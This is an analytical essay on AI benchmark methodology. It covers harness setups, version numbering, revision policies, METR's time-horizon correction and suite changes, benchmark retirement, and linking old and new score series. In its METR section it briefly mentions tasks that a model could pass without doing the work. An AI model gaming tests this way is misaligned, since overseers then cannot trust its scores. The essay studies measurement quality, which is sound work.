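| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

GPT-6 Astra's successor gained 7.6 points under the Standard setup and 0.1 under the Provider Adapter, but anyone who compares the 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra with the 100% for its successor will see a gain of 37 points. Which company is ahead also depends on the setup: Claude Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points in the first column and trails it by two in the second.

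OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, opens by giving the score as 99.9% without naming the setup. News outlets then compared that figure with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard setup. TNW acknowledges in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own coverage did this too. The proper comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%, which is still a very large gain. The summary table in ARC Prize's *Results* also omits the setup, listing 100.00% for GPT-6.2 and 97.72% for Fable 5.2 in a column headed only "ARC-AGI-3". The second figure is almost certainly a Provider Adapter score, but readers have to work that out from other sources.

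Reports also need to record more than the setup's name. GPT-6 Astra scored from 17.5% to 62.7% in the Standard setup, depending on its reasoning effort, and from 96.7% to 99.9% across all six effort levels with the Provider Adapter. The name "Provider Adapter" covers different software for each company. Around the time of the Opus 4.8 result, ARC Prize rewrote the Standard setup's default prompt to explicitly invite models to carry notes forward. The change is visible in ARC Prize's public code, but the label "Standard" has no version number, so a reader who sees only the leaderboard can't tell which prompt a model received.

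The Standard setup is better for comparing models under equal conditions, while the Provider Adapter setup better shows what customers can get from the product. The higher score is usually more relevant for judging danger, because people who want to misuse a model can turn on the same features.

### Numbering versions and keeping the old ones

Once the definition is written down, the producer should give it a version number and print that number beside every score. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, combines many benchmarks into an "Intelligence Index". GPT-6 Astra scored 61 on this index in September 2026. Two months later, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put GPT-6.2 Astra five points above GPT-6 Astra and described the older model as level with a model that scored 57. GPT-6 Astra's score had fallen by about four points, most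 likely because Artificial Analysis had changed the index. The company had released version 4.2, with harder tasks, the day after its September test of GPT-6 Astra, and by November OpenAI was citing version 5.0.1. A reader who compared the 61 from September with the new model's 62 would see a gain of one point instead of five.

Version numbers are becoming common. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the benchmarks in OpenAI's launch charts for GPT-6.2, and most have version numbers, including an internal test labelled "v2". Readers can at least tell from that label that they shouldn't compare the test's scores with those from version 1, though outsiders can't check what changed.

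To decide whether a change needs a new version, the producer can ask whether the same model could get a different score because of it. Software developers already use a numbering scheme that suits the possible answers:

| Could the same model's score change? | What to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, enough to matter | New main number: 2.0 becomes 3.0 | A new scoring rule, or two categories merged into one |
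| Yes, but only slightly | New second number: 2.0 becomes 2.1 | Replacing three broken prompts out of 1,000, which can move a score by at most 0.3 points |
| No | Keep the number and add a dated note | A new name for a category |

Small changes can add up, as they did in Britain's unemployment count. Ten changes of 0.3 points in the same direction move a score by three points without triggering a new main number. The producer should compare each small update with the last main version and give the test a new main number once the total effect is large enough to matter.

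The producer should also keep every vintage, meaning a copy of the figures and notes as they stood on each publication date. In June 2026 the notes to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* described the types of system on it without mentioning two setups. By September ARC Prize had added a sentence naming both. Without the June copy to show that the policy changed over the summer, someone reading the September notes might assume that readers had always had both kinds of score.

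Old copies also show which notes nobody has updated. The September notes still limited the leaderboard to systems that cost less than $10,000 to run, although ARC Prize had promised to list GPT-6 Astra. Every run it reported for that model cost more than $17,000.

### Merged and renamed categories at OpenAI

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (May 2026) announces two changes in a note under its main safety table. OpenAI merged its tests for "hate" and "harassment" into one because they overlapped. It also renamed "violence" to "gore" to avoid confusion with a separate test of whether a model helps people commit violence, and said that the renamed test had not changed. In the scheme above, the merger needs a new main version and the renaming needs only a note.

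The table gives the share of answers that did not break OpenAI's rules, for the new model and three predecessors. For hate, the share was 90.4% for GPT-5.3 Instant, the previous production model, and 82.7% for GPT-5.5 Instant. OpenAI compared the two models' results with an exact paired McNemar test, which uses only the prompts where one model passed and the other failed. Both models must therefore have answered the same prompts, which makes the comparison fair.

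Comparing the new card with earlier ones is harder. Suppose a model passed 180 of the 200 prompts in the old hate test, or 90%, and 75 of the 100 in the old harassment test. If the two tests had no prompts in common, the model would pass 255 of 300 in the merged test, or 85%. Its "hate" score would drop by five points even though none of its answers had changed. To correct for this, readers need the number of prompts in each old test, the number OpenAI removed as duplicates, and at least one model's scores on both old tests and the merged one, none of which the note or table gives.

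OpenAI also took the older models' scores from the latest versions of those models, and warned that the results may differ slightly from those published at launch. If GPT-5.3 Instant's hate score differs from the one in its own card, the cause could be an update to the model, random variation or the merger. Giving each model a dated identifier, with its original score in brackets, would rule out some of these explanations.

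The renamed category had the steepest fall in the table, from 86.7% to 70.3%, so the share of rule-breaking answers more than doubled. OpenAI explained the new name, put the older models' scores in the same row, and marked the decline as statistically significant, which makes it less likely that it chose a milder name to soften bad news. Readers who find the note lose nothing from the renaming, but anyone searching the card for "violence" to continue an old series could easily conclude that the test had disappeared. The old name should therefore stay in brackets for a few releases.

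OpenAI did better when it changed how it scores HealthBench, its test of medical advice. The test tended to reward long answers because they have more chances to include something the graders want, so OpenAI began to adjust the scores for length. On the main test, a model loses 2.99 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000 and gains at the same rate for shorter answers.

| Model | HealthBench score without adjustment | HealthBench score with adjustment |
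|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 50.8 | 49.6 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 51.5 | 50.6 |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 47.9 | 49.6 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 50.9 | 51.4 |

Without the adjustment, GPT-5.5 Instant scores 3.0 points higher than GPT-5.3 Instant and about the same as GPT-5.1 Instant. With it, the gain over GPT-5.3 Instant shrinks to 1.8 points, and GPT-5.5 Instant scores highest of the four models. OpenAI published both sets of scores and the average answer length, so readers can check the calculation and decide which result is more useful to them. At the same time, OpenAI switched to an updated implementation of HealthBench and recalculated the older models' scores, but the table does not show how much this switch affected the results.

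### Setting the rules for revisions in advance

A revision policy is a producer's promise about how it will change its figures, made before it knows which ones will need changing. Without one, a company can correct errors that hurt it faster than errors that help it.

Official statistics offer a good model. The European code of practice requires statistics offices to give notice of major changes, announce release times in advance and publicise corrections of errors as soon as possible. All users should get new figures at the same time, and an office that lets anyone see them earlier must limit, justify and disclose that access. The International Monetary Fund's Data Quality Assessment Framework adds that offices should revise figures on a regular, published schedule, mark preliminary figures as preliminary and publish studies of their past revisions. Such studies would show, for instance,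 whether first estimates are usually too favourable.

For an AI metric, the policy could look like this:

| Kind of change | Notice | What to publish |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled revision, such as adding further runs to a preliminary score | Date set when the first score appears | Old and new scores |
| Correction of an error | None; correct it at once | Old and new scores for every affected model, with the cause |
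| Redefinition | A month, and before testing the next model | The new record, the reason, and existing models' scores under both versions |
| Emergency change, for example after test items leak | None | What happened, when, and which scores are now doubtful |

British officials gave six months' notice of their 1998 crime-counting rules. That is too long for companies that release a new model every few weeks, so the one-month period in the table is a compromise. Settling the new rule before testing the next model matters more than the exact period.

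The policy should also say how large a change must be before the producer has to explain it. When a developer rescores stored answers, there is no random variation in the answers, so every change has a cause that the developer can name. A fresh run of the same model is different, because models do not give the same answer every time. With 1,000 prompts and a failure rate of 8%, two independent runs would differ in 95% of cases by less than

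$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.08 \times 0.92}{1000}} \approx 2.4 \text{ percentage points}$$

Runs that share the same prompts usually differ by less than 2.4 points, so a producer of this test could promise to explain any larger change. The limit has to be lower for rarer failures, because otherwise their rate could halve without explanation.

OpenAI's launch of GPT-6 Astra shows why such a limit is useful. TNW reports that a Fortune journalist compared archived copies of the launch announcement and found that OpenAI had changed five figures after publication. The model's hallucination rate, the share of its answers with invented facts, went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2%. The score listed for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on a mathematics benchmark fell by almost ten points, then rose by about half that amount. OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points between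 runs and setups. That is true, but with 1,000 test items, chance would not usually produce a fall from 4.2% to 2%. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, pointed out that OpenAI's system card did not give the number of items in the hallucination test, so outsiders can't properly calculate whether chance could explain the change.

Most, but not all, of the changes favoured OpenAI's models. An expert quoted by Fortune said that scores often shift in the last hours before a launch, and he proposed requiring companies to say what changed whenever they revise a published figure. Doing so would take almost no effort and would have spared OpenAI much of the suspicion.

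Unequal access caused confusion at the same launch. Journalists who received the announcement early saw an ARC-AGI-3 score of 98.6%, while the public version gave 99.9%. ARC Prize's results include both figures, the first at maximum reasoning effort and the second two levels below it, so OpenAI probably just picked a different run. Early notice matters even more when a benchmark's rules are about to change, because a maintainer who tells one developer about a new scoring rule first gives that developer extra time to train for it.

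### How METR corrected an error

METR measures AI progress in "time horizons". A model's 50% time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for a task that the model is expected to complete half the time. On 3 March 2026 METR corrected an error in how it calculated these figures. The correction lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20% and changed those of earlier models less.

METR gives each model around 230 tasks, from a few seconds' work to more than 20 hours'. It then draws a curve through the results showing how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer:

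$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log h - \log t)}}$$

Here $p$ is the chance of success on a task of length $t$, $h$ is the time horizon, and $\beta$ controls how steeply the curve falls. METR meant to choose the $h$ and $\beta$ that best fitted the results, but its calculation also included a penalty on $\beta^2$, which favoured gentler slopes. Statisticians often add such penalties on purpose to stop a curve from fitting random noise, a technique called regularization, but METR judged this one a mistake.

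Strong models fail so few tasks that their time horizons lie near the upper end of the test's task lengths, where METR has little data and the estimate depends largely on the slope of the curve. Suppose that a model completes 80% of one-hour tasks. If the curve passes through that point with a slope of 0.60, it reaches 50% at 10.1 hours, which is the model's time horizon. Reducing the slope by 8%, to 0.55, lengthens the time horizon by 23%, to 12.4 hours. The penalty made time horizons too long for strong models and too short for weak models, which fail most tasks, so progress over the years looked faster than it was.

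In one dated line of the update log on *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR reports that it corrected a regularization mistake affecting its measurements. A separate METR post gives the old and new formulas and compares every model's estimate before and after the correction. METR also publishes its code and data, so outsiders can repeat the calculation. This is a good correction, and METR had no obvious interest in making it, since the group warns about fast AI progress and the new figures made progress look slower.

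The log doesn't give the size or direction of the change, so a reader who doesn't find the separate post learns only that something was wrong. METR also kept the label "Time Horizon 1.1" for the corrected figures. This was a revision rather than a redefinition, since the definition had not changed, but a citation of version 1.1 without a date could refer to either set of figures. Calling the corrected figures 1.1.1 would have avoided the ambiguity. METR does keep the original version 1.0, from March 2025, beside the current one.

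METR's post also illustrates the difference between an error and a choice of method. Other reasonable curves would lower recent models' time horizons by up to 35%, a larger change than the mistake caused. Capping task lengths at eight hours, because METR may have overestimated the longest ones, would lower the time horizons by 10 to 15%. METR reported these effects without changing its official figures. That was sensible because its stated method specifies a single curve, though other methods are just as defensible. If METR changed methods whenever a better one appeared, the series would have a break every few months. An error is different because the published figure does not follow from the producer's own rules, and the producer should correct it however small it is.

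The 20% correction was also small compared with METR's stated uncertainty, which is often a factor of two in either direction. But the mistake shifted the estimates for all the strongest models in the same direction, whereas random uncertainty affects each model separately, so the correction mattered more to readers interested in the trend than the wide margins suggest.

### Retiring a benchmark

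When a metric no longer works, the producer should take as much care in retiring it as in changing it. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified because of flawed problems and leaked solutions in the benchmark, and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

Retiring the benchmark was a better choice than removing the flawed problems and publishing the rest as a new version. OpenAI had audited only problems that one of its own models failed to solve consistently, so dropping the roughly 82 flawed ones would have favoured that model and any other that failed the same problems. A model that scored 80.9% without solving any of them would have risen to about 97%. To repair the benchmark fairly, OpenAI would also have had to audit the problems its model had solved, including checking for tests that accept wrong code. Even then, the leaked solutions would have remained in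 the models' training data.

A proper closing entry for SWE-bench Verified would add to what OpenAI published the rule that triggered the decision and final scores for several models on both the old and new benchmarks, so that the old series has a clear end and the new one a known starting point. A producer can set such a rule years ahead, for example by promising to review a test once the best score comes within five points of the highest attainable score, or once any model can recite the answers. Without a rule set in advance, a developer can wait to report a benchmark's faults until competitors overtake it.

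The problems are still public, and Epoch AI has continued to publish scores on most of them, so OpenAI could end only its own series of scores. When a company stops reporting a test that others still run, readers can see whether its newer models do worse on it. They can't do this when a company retires a private safety test, so the company should first give an outside evaluator a working copy.

ARC Prize takes a more gradual approach. It is working on ARC-AGI-4, which it hopes to launch in early 2027, but its summary table still lists scores for all three existing generations. Several leading models score 98.5% on the oldest one, so those scores can no longer be used to rank them, but they do show that a newer model has not lost an ability its predecessors had. Results from safety tests that every model passes are useful for the same reason.

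### What reporting standards require

Two existing standards cover different parts of the definition record. STREAM (McCaslin et al., 2025) is a checklist for how system cards should report tests of chemical and biological dangers. A developer following it would describe the number and type of questions, the scoring method, the version of the model tested, the safeguards active during the test, and the techniques used to get the best performance from the model. These details would fill in most of the seven entries, including the ones missing from many of the examples above. But STREAM only covers the contents of a single report, so a company could use different tests in two consecutive reports, meet the standard both times, and leave readers to find the differences themselves.

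The industry consortium MLCommons released the first full version of its safety benchmark, AILuminate, in December 2024. MLCommons gives each release a version number and runs the same test for every company, so models graded under the same version faced the same rules. However, AILuminate grades models relative to a reference system built from smaller, openly available models. If a later version uses a safer reference system, a model could get a lower grade for the same answers. Anyone who follows the grades over time therefore also needs the underlying rate of unsafe answers.

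A developer could combine the two by using STREAM's list for each test and adding a version number, a list of changes since the last report, and scores for one older model under both versions.

### Recording a test without leaking it

Developers have good reason to leave test questions out of the public record. Once the questions are public, future models may learn the answers in training, and questions about biological weapons could help an attacker. But these concerns apply to only one of the seven entries. OpenAI could publish the number of prompts in its hallucination test, or the dated version of every model it compared, without revealing any prompts.

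The producer can also prove that secret items have stayed the same by publishing a hash of each one. A hash is a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file. Changing one letter of the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody can work out the file's contents from the hash. Before hashing an item, the producer adds a long random code to it so that outsiders can't find the text by guessing. When the producer releases the next version of the test, readers can compare the two lists of hashes. If 940 of 1,000 hashes are the same, the producer has kept 940 items and changed or removed 60. When the producer retires an item, it can publish the text and the code, and anyone can check that they match the old hash.

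Hashes can't show that the questions are good or that the developer ran them. Establishing both takes a trusted reviewer who reads the questions in confidence, checks a sample of the grading, and publishes a statement about what changed. The reviewer needs the independence discussed in the previous section, since readers are relying on the reviewer's word.

Secret items can still leak during testing. To test a model that runs only on its developer's servers, an evaluator has to send the questions there. ARC Prize calls its main set of games "semi-private" for this reason. METR uses a hosting company for openly available models only if the company keeps no data from the private tasks.

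A small public sample shows readers what a test is like, and comparing scores on public and private items can reveal a leak. About 15% of METR's tasks are public. Most models have similar time horizons with and without them, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell from just under 12 hours to 7 hours and 11 minutes when METR left them out. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks. METR traced most of the difference to five public tasks about AI research, which Opus 4.6 was unusually good at, and considered the scores legitimate. The comparison would have been more conclusive if METR had chosen the public tasks at random, because a large gap would then have been hard to explain by the type of task.

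## Joining an old series to a new one

Once a metric has a new version, careful readers stop comparing its values with the old ones. Many still want the comparison because they follow the metric for its long-run trend. The producer can often provide it by linking, which uses cases measured under both versions to put old and new values on one scale. Readers can trust the result only if the change affected all the cases in much the same way.

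### Linking factors

The simplest link is a single number. The producer runs both versions side by side on the same case and divides the new value by the old one:

$$k = \frac{\text{new value}}{\text{old value}} \qquad \text{linked past value} = k \times \text{old value}$$

In the worked example at the start, a developer dropped 100 ambiguous prompts from its safety test, and the same model's failure rate went from 8.0% to 4.4%, a factor of 0.556. The developer's next model failed 5.0% of the new test. The developer never ran the old test on that model, but dividing 5.0% by 0.556 gives an estimate of 9.0%. That estimate assumes the new model would fail 45 of the 100 dropped prompts. If it would fail only 10, its rate on the old test would be 5.5%, and it would be safer than its predecessor instead of more dangerous. If it would fail 60, the rate would be 10.5%.

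Checking that assumption requires several overlapping cases. A single factor is reasonable if the ratios are close together, but not if they drift over time or differ between high and low values. The usual average is the geometric mean, because a doubling and a halving should cancel out. The geometric mean of 2 and 0.5 is 1, while their arithmetic mean is 1.25.

The choice of scale also affects the result. The developer's change raised the model's pass rate from 92.0% to 95.6%, a factor of 1.039. Multiplying an older model's 98% pass rate on the old test by that factor gives an impossible 101.8%. Scaling failure rates instead avoids this particular problem, since the older model's 2% becomes 1.1%. For scores that range from near 0% to near 100%, statisticians usually add a constant to the log-odds, $\log(p/(1-p))$, which keeps every result between 0% and 100%.

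### Back-casting

A producer that can recalculate the old values, as British statisticians did for the unemployment count, doesn't need a factor.

The work needed to join old AI test results to new ones depends on what changed in the test. If the developer has only removed prompts or changed the scoring rule, it can rescore stored answers, which takes little effort. If it has added prompts or changed the test setup, it has to run the old models again. A company can do this for its own retired models as long as it keeps them, but outside evaluators lose access when the company withdraws a model.

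A 2023 model rerun with 2026 tools may do better than anyone could have made it do at the time. The new value is right for measuring how much the models themselves have improved, but the original value is better for showing what people could do with AI in 2023.

### Common test items

When few models have taken both versions, the producer can use the tasks that both versions share. Item response theory, a set of methods from educational testing, estimates the difficulty of each task and the ability of each model together:

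$$P(\text{model } m \text{ solves task } i) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a_i(C_m - D_i)}}$$

Here $C_m$ is the model's ability, $D_i$ is the task's difficulty, and $a_i$ is the task's discrimination, or how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time. If $a_i$ is 1, a model succeeds 73% of the time when its ability is one unit above the difficulty, and 88% of the time when it is two units above.

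Suppose an older model took only the old test, a newer model took only the new one, and each solved 60%. We can't tell from those scores which model is better. But if the tests share 100 tasks of similar difficulty, and the older model solved 50% of them and the newer one 73%, then the newer model is one unit more able. Since their overall scores were equal, the rest of the new test must be harder than the rest of the old one.

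The scale has no natural zero or unit, so two separate analyses can give different numbers for the same ability. The shared tasks provide the conversion:

$$C_{\text{new scale}} = u\,C_{\text{old scale}} + v, \qquad u = \frac{s_{\text{new}}}{s_{\text{old}}}, \qquad v = \bar{D}_{\text{new}} - u\,\bar{D}_{\text{old}}$$

where $\bar{D}$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the shared tasks' difficulties on each scale.

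Linking two series through shared tasks works only if those tasks stayed equally hard. If the solutions to some of them leaked, later models score higher on those tasks than their ability warrants, and the link overstates that ability. The producer can look for leaks by plotting each shared task's old difficulty against its new difficulty. Most tasks should lie near a straight line, and any that lie far from it are unsafe to use for the link.

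### METR's move from 170 tasks to 228

METR's time horizons are a good test of these methods because METR published old and new values for the same models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure, which is how long humans take to do tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. METR now calls that first version Time Horizon 1.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* replaced the earlier version in January 2026. METR added 73 tasks and left 102 unchanged. It removed 15 and altered 53, mostly because instructions were confusing, the scoring had errors, or a model could pass without doing the work. The number of tasks that would take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, although METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the rest. The longer tasks made the results for strong models more precise. For Claude Opus 4.5, the top of the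 uncertainty range fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate.

METR needs a link between its old and new versions even though both measure time horizons in minutes. METR uses the time a task takes a person as a proxy for the task's difficulty. Two tasks that each take a person an hour can differ greatly in how hard they are for an AI model, so a different set of one-hour tasks can give the same model a different time horizon.

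METR re-estimated 14 of its 33 models. It skipped the others because their developers had withdrawn them, because they needed large changes to the test software, or because they were too far behind the leading models to affect the trend. The announcement gives both values for seven models:

| Model | Time Horizon 1 (minutes) | Time Horizon 1.1 (minutes) | New ÷ old |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | 1.11 |
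| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | 1.55 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | 1.17 |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | 1.29 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 | 60 | 1.07 |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 | 3.6 | 0.42 |
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 | 3.5 | 0.65 |

The new suite raised the results for all five newer models (geometric mean ratio 1.23) and lowered them for both versions of GPT-4 (0.52). The geometric mean of all seven ratios is 0.96, so a producer who looked only at that average would conclude that the new tasks hardly mattered.

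A single factor can't represent the difference in growth between METR's old and new time horizon values. Multiplying every old value by 0.96 moves the line on METR's logarithmic chart down slightly without changing its slope. Between the March 2023 version of GPT-4 and Opus 4.5, the time horizon doubled 5.7 times according to the old values, with or without that adjustment, and 6.5 times according to the new ones.

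A link with two parameters does better. Fitting a straight line to the logarithms of the seven pairs gives

$$\log_2(\text{new}) \approx -1.53 + 1.26\,\log_2(\text{old})$$

The 1.26 means that each doubling on the old scale corresponds to 1.26 doublings on the new one. This line fits the published pairs much better than a single conversion factor does, but it depends heavily on two models, and METR's announcement has no pairs between 8.5 and 56 minutes. The line is unsuitable for converting the time horizons of models weaker than GPT-4.

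### Separating new tasks from new software

METR changed its test software at the same time as its tasks. It moved from Vivaria, which it had built itself, to Inspect, an open-source system from the UK AI Security Institute. If it had simply compared the old setup with the new one, it could not have said which change mattered. Instead, it ran three models in all four combinations (time horizons in minutes, some rounded by METR):

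| Model | Old tasks, old software | Old tasks, new software | New tasks, old software | New tasks, new software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |

o3's result rose 27%, from 94 to 119 minutes. Changing the tasks first raises the result by 23%, and then changing the software raises it by another 3%. Changing the software first lowers the result by 17%, and then changing the tasks raises it by 53%. Neither order is more correct, and averaging them attributes a 37% rise to the tasks and an 8% fall to the software.

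METR concluded that the software caused a relatively small share of the changes. That fits the results for o3 and Sonnet 3.7 but is less clear for GPT-4o, whose time horizon on the old tasks fell by a third when only the software changed. GPT-4o and o3 both did significantly better with the old software, perhaps because its prompts suited them. With the same software change, Sonnet 4.5's time horizon on the old tasks rose from 122 minutes to 164, while Opus 4.5's fell from 289 to 270.

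The change of software can't explain the whole change in slope. Shortly before OpenAI retired the March 2023 version of GPT-4, METR tested it on the new tasks with the old software. That model's 35% fall therefore came from the new tasks and chance.

### How the trend changed

The change of suite had different effects on METR's doubling times depending on the period:

| Models released | Doubling time, Time Horizon 1 | Doubling time, Time Horizon 1.1 |
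|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 197 days, with old values for the earliest models |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

For models since 2023, the doubling time fell by 21%. METR describes this as 20% more rapid progress, but a 21% shorter doubling time means 26% more doublings a year, 2.8 instead of 2.2. The time horizon grows 4.6-fold a year at the old rate and 6.9-fold at the new one. An extrapolation from Opus 4.5's 320 minutes reaches a working month of 160 hours about five and a half months sooner with the new doubling time.

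METR fitted the two trends to somewhat different lists of models, which could have caused some of the drop, but probably not much of it. A trend fitted to only the seven models in the table above has a doubling time of about 174 days with the old values and 138 days with the new ones, also a fall of 21%.

The new figure of 131 days is just inside the old trend's uncertainty range of 129 to 211 days. METR points out that this range describes the variation expected from an entirely new set of tasks, while the two suites share many of theirs, so the difference is less likely to be due to chance than the range alone would suggest. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. It had no strict rule for selecting them, and it accepts the change in what it measures because it considers the new suite better.

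The doubling time for the long trend since 2019 stayed near 196 days, but this is weak evidence that the old and new series agree, because METR could not re-estimate GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 and joined their old values to the new values of later models. Both versions of GPT-4 lost a third or more of their time horizon on the new suite. If the three earlier models would have lost as much, the long trend would be steeper than the joined line. The joined points also fit a straight line slightly less well than the old ones did.

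Readers can easily confuse a change of suite with a change of period. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay written after the update, treats faster estimated progress as the most important news and gives METR's old estimate as a doubling every seven months. That figure describes the years since 2019. Comparing it with the new estimate of 131 days gives an increase of 0.9 doublings a year, of which 0.3 comes from starting in 2023 and 0.6 from the new suite. For the trend since 2024, about two-thirds of the increase comes from the later start and was already visible in the old series.

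### A second suite in November 2026

Time Horizon 1.1 ran out of difficult tasks almost immediately. METR added Claude Opus 4.6 to its chart in February. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the model's estimated time horizon as about 12 hours, with an uncertainty range of 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, METR marked all measurements above 16 hours as unreliable.

In November METR published results from a second suite, Time Horizon 2. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months (about 110 days) and that public models had reached up to 27 hours. That doubling is faster than the 131 days Time Horizon 1.1 gave for models since 2023 but slower than the 89 days it gave for models since 2024. To tell whether the new tasks changed the trend, readers need both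 suites' results for the same models over the same dates.

METR can link the two suites only through models that both can measure. If a model scores above 16 hours on Time Horizon 1.1, the ratio of its new value to its old one is unreliable, however precise the new value is. The ratio is also unreliable for weak models if they fail nearly every task on a harder suite. METR needs enough models between these extremes, at different levels, to see whether the ratio is constant, which it was not last time.

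Checking an old forecast against a new series also requires a link between the old series and the new one. In January 2026 Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, and by March she thought this far too low. The 27 hours METR reported in November looks close to her forecast, but it comes from tasks that weren't in the suite she had in mind. Without a link, we can't use it to tell whether she was right in January or in March.

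The November update also includes work that requires judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff found none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR's earlier suites used tasks that a program could score, so results like these belong in a separate series.

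### Which findings survive a change of method

Other researchers have reanalysed METR's data without changing the tasks. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questioned the assumption that tasks become steadily harder for AI as the time they take people increases. They replaced the straight line in METR's formula with a flexible curve $f$:

$$P(\text{model } m \text{ solves a task of length } t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(C_m - b\,f(\log_2 t))}}$$

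Here $t$ is the number of minutes the task takes a person, $C_m$ is the model's ability, and $b$ is a slope that all models share. The flexible curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. On tasks the two statisticians had left out of the fit, it predicted results better than the straight line did on all twelve of their measures of accuracy.

A model that goes from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one that goes from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both time horizons grew tenfold. The values for both GPT-4 models on METR's old and new suites lie in the flat region, so the largest change in the table, from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, may reflect only a small difference in ability. The steeper trend since 2023 depends on those two models, so it is less certain that the new suite revealed faster progress.

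Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. Their estimates of the models' abilities, $C_m$, were also almost identical to METR's original estimates once both were on the same scale. METR's chart therefore seems to be a good record of ability on its tasks, even where the number of minutes is misleading.

Because METR fits a separate slope for each model, better results on short tasks can lower a model's time horizon. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, reports that if Opus 4.6's failures on short tasks were changed to passes, its time horizon would fall by about 25%. The best-fitting curve becomes steeper and reaches 50% sooner. A producer that adds easy tasks to a suite could lower a strong model's time horizon in the same way. A shared slope reduces this risk, and Nguyen and Fithian found that it also predicted results better than separate slopes on eleven of their twelve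 measures.

The human times are uncertain too. METR usually averages the successful attempts of about four people, and for 29% of tasks it relies on an expert's figure. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried this uncertainty through the whole calculation. *Improving Curve Fitting for AI Capability Time Horizons* tried a curve that can take any shape as long as success never rises with task length. The effects compare with METR's change of suite as follows:

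| What changed | Doubling time | Time horizons |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty in human times included (ErnestScribbler) | Moves by less than 10% | Uncertainty ranges widen by 14% |
| Failed human attempts included (ErnestScribbler) | Moves by less than 10% | Rise by 28–47% |
| All human times wrong by the typical difference between people (ErnestScribbler) | Moves by less than 10% | Change by a factor of 2.3 up or down |
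| Curve of any falling shape (*Improving Curve Fitting*) | From 121 to about 130 days | Differ from model to model |
| New suite (METR) | From 165 to 131 days | Fall by up to 57% or rise by up to 55% |

None of these changes in analysis moved the doubling time as much as the change of tasks did. This is partly because making every human time too short by the same factor makes every time horizon too short by that factor, which leaves the doubling time unchanged. Only an error that varies with task length can change it. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had introduced such an error by giving the harder tasks to more skilled people. If so, those people would have finished sooner than typical professionals, making the longest tasks look too short and leading METR to underestimate the speed of progress.

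The order of the models is also fairly robust. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied METR's curve and a differently shaped one to a collection of mathematical programming problems. Both curves gave nearly the same ranking and similar time horizons.

Forecasts are much more fragile. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four models of progress to the Time Horizon 1.1 data. All four fitted about equally well and gave similar results for the past, but their forecasts differed widely. The same analysis estimates that the published 80% time horizons are off by an order of magnitude. METR (2026) acknowledges that its 80% figures are not fully independent of the 50% ones, because its curve has too few parameters to fit them separately.

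The data therefore support rapid exponential growth since 2023, with a doubling time of roughly four to six months. They provide much weaker support for any particular number of hours, for treating every doubling as an equal step, or for predicting when models will manage a month of work.

### Epoch's Capabilities Index

METR has to build a new suite each time models outgrow the old one. The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, avoids this by combining many existing benchmarks and adding new ones as they appear. It uses the same item response formula as above but treats each whole benchmark as a single item:

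$$\text{score}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a_b(C_m - D_b)}}$$

Models that have been run on both an old benchmark and a new one link the two, because their scores show how much harder the new one is. A model run only on the new benchmark can then be placed on the same scale as models from years earlier, as long as a chain of shared models and benchmarks connects them.

The disadvantage is that nobody can say what one point means. According to Lewis, Epoch first gave GPT-5 a score of 2.7 and later 150 because it had changed the scale's zero and unit. The relative sizes of the gaps between models stayed the same, as they would in a switch from Celsius to Fahrenheit. But it makes no sense to call a model with 150 points 2% better than one with 147. A reader who misses the change of scale might also think GPT-5 had improved fiftyfold.

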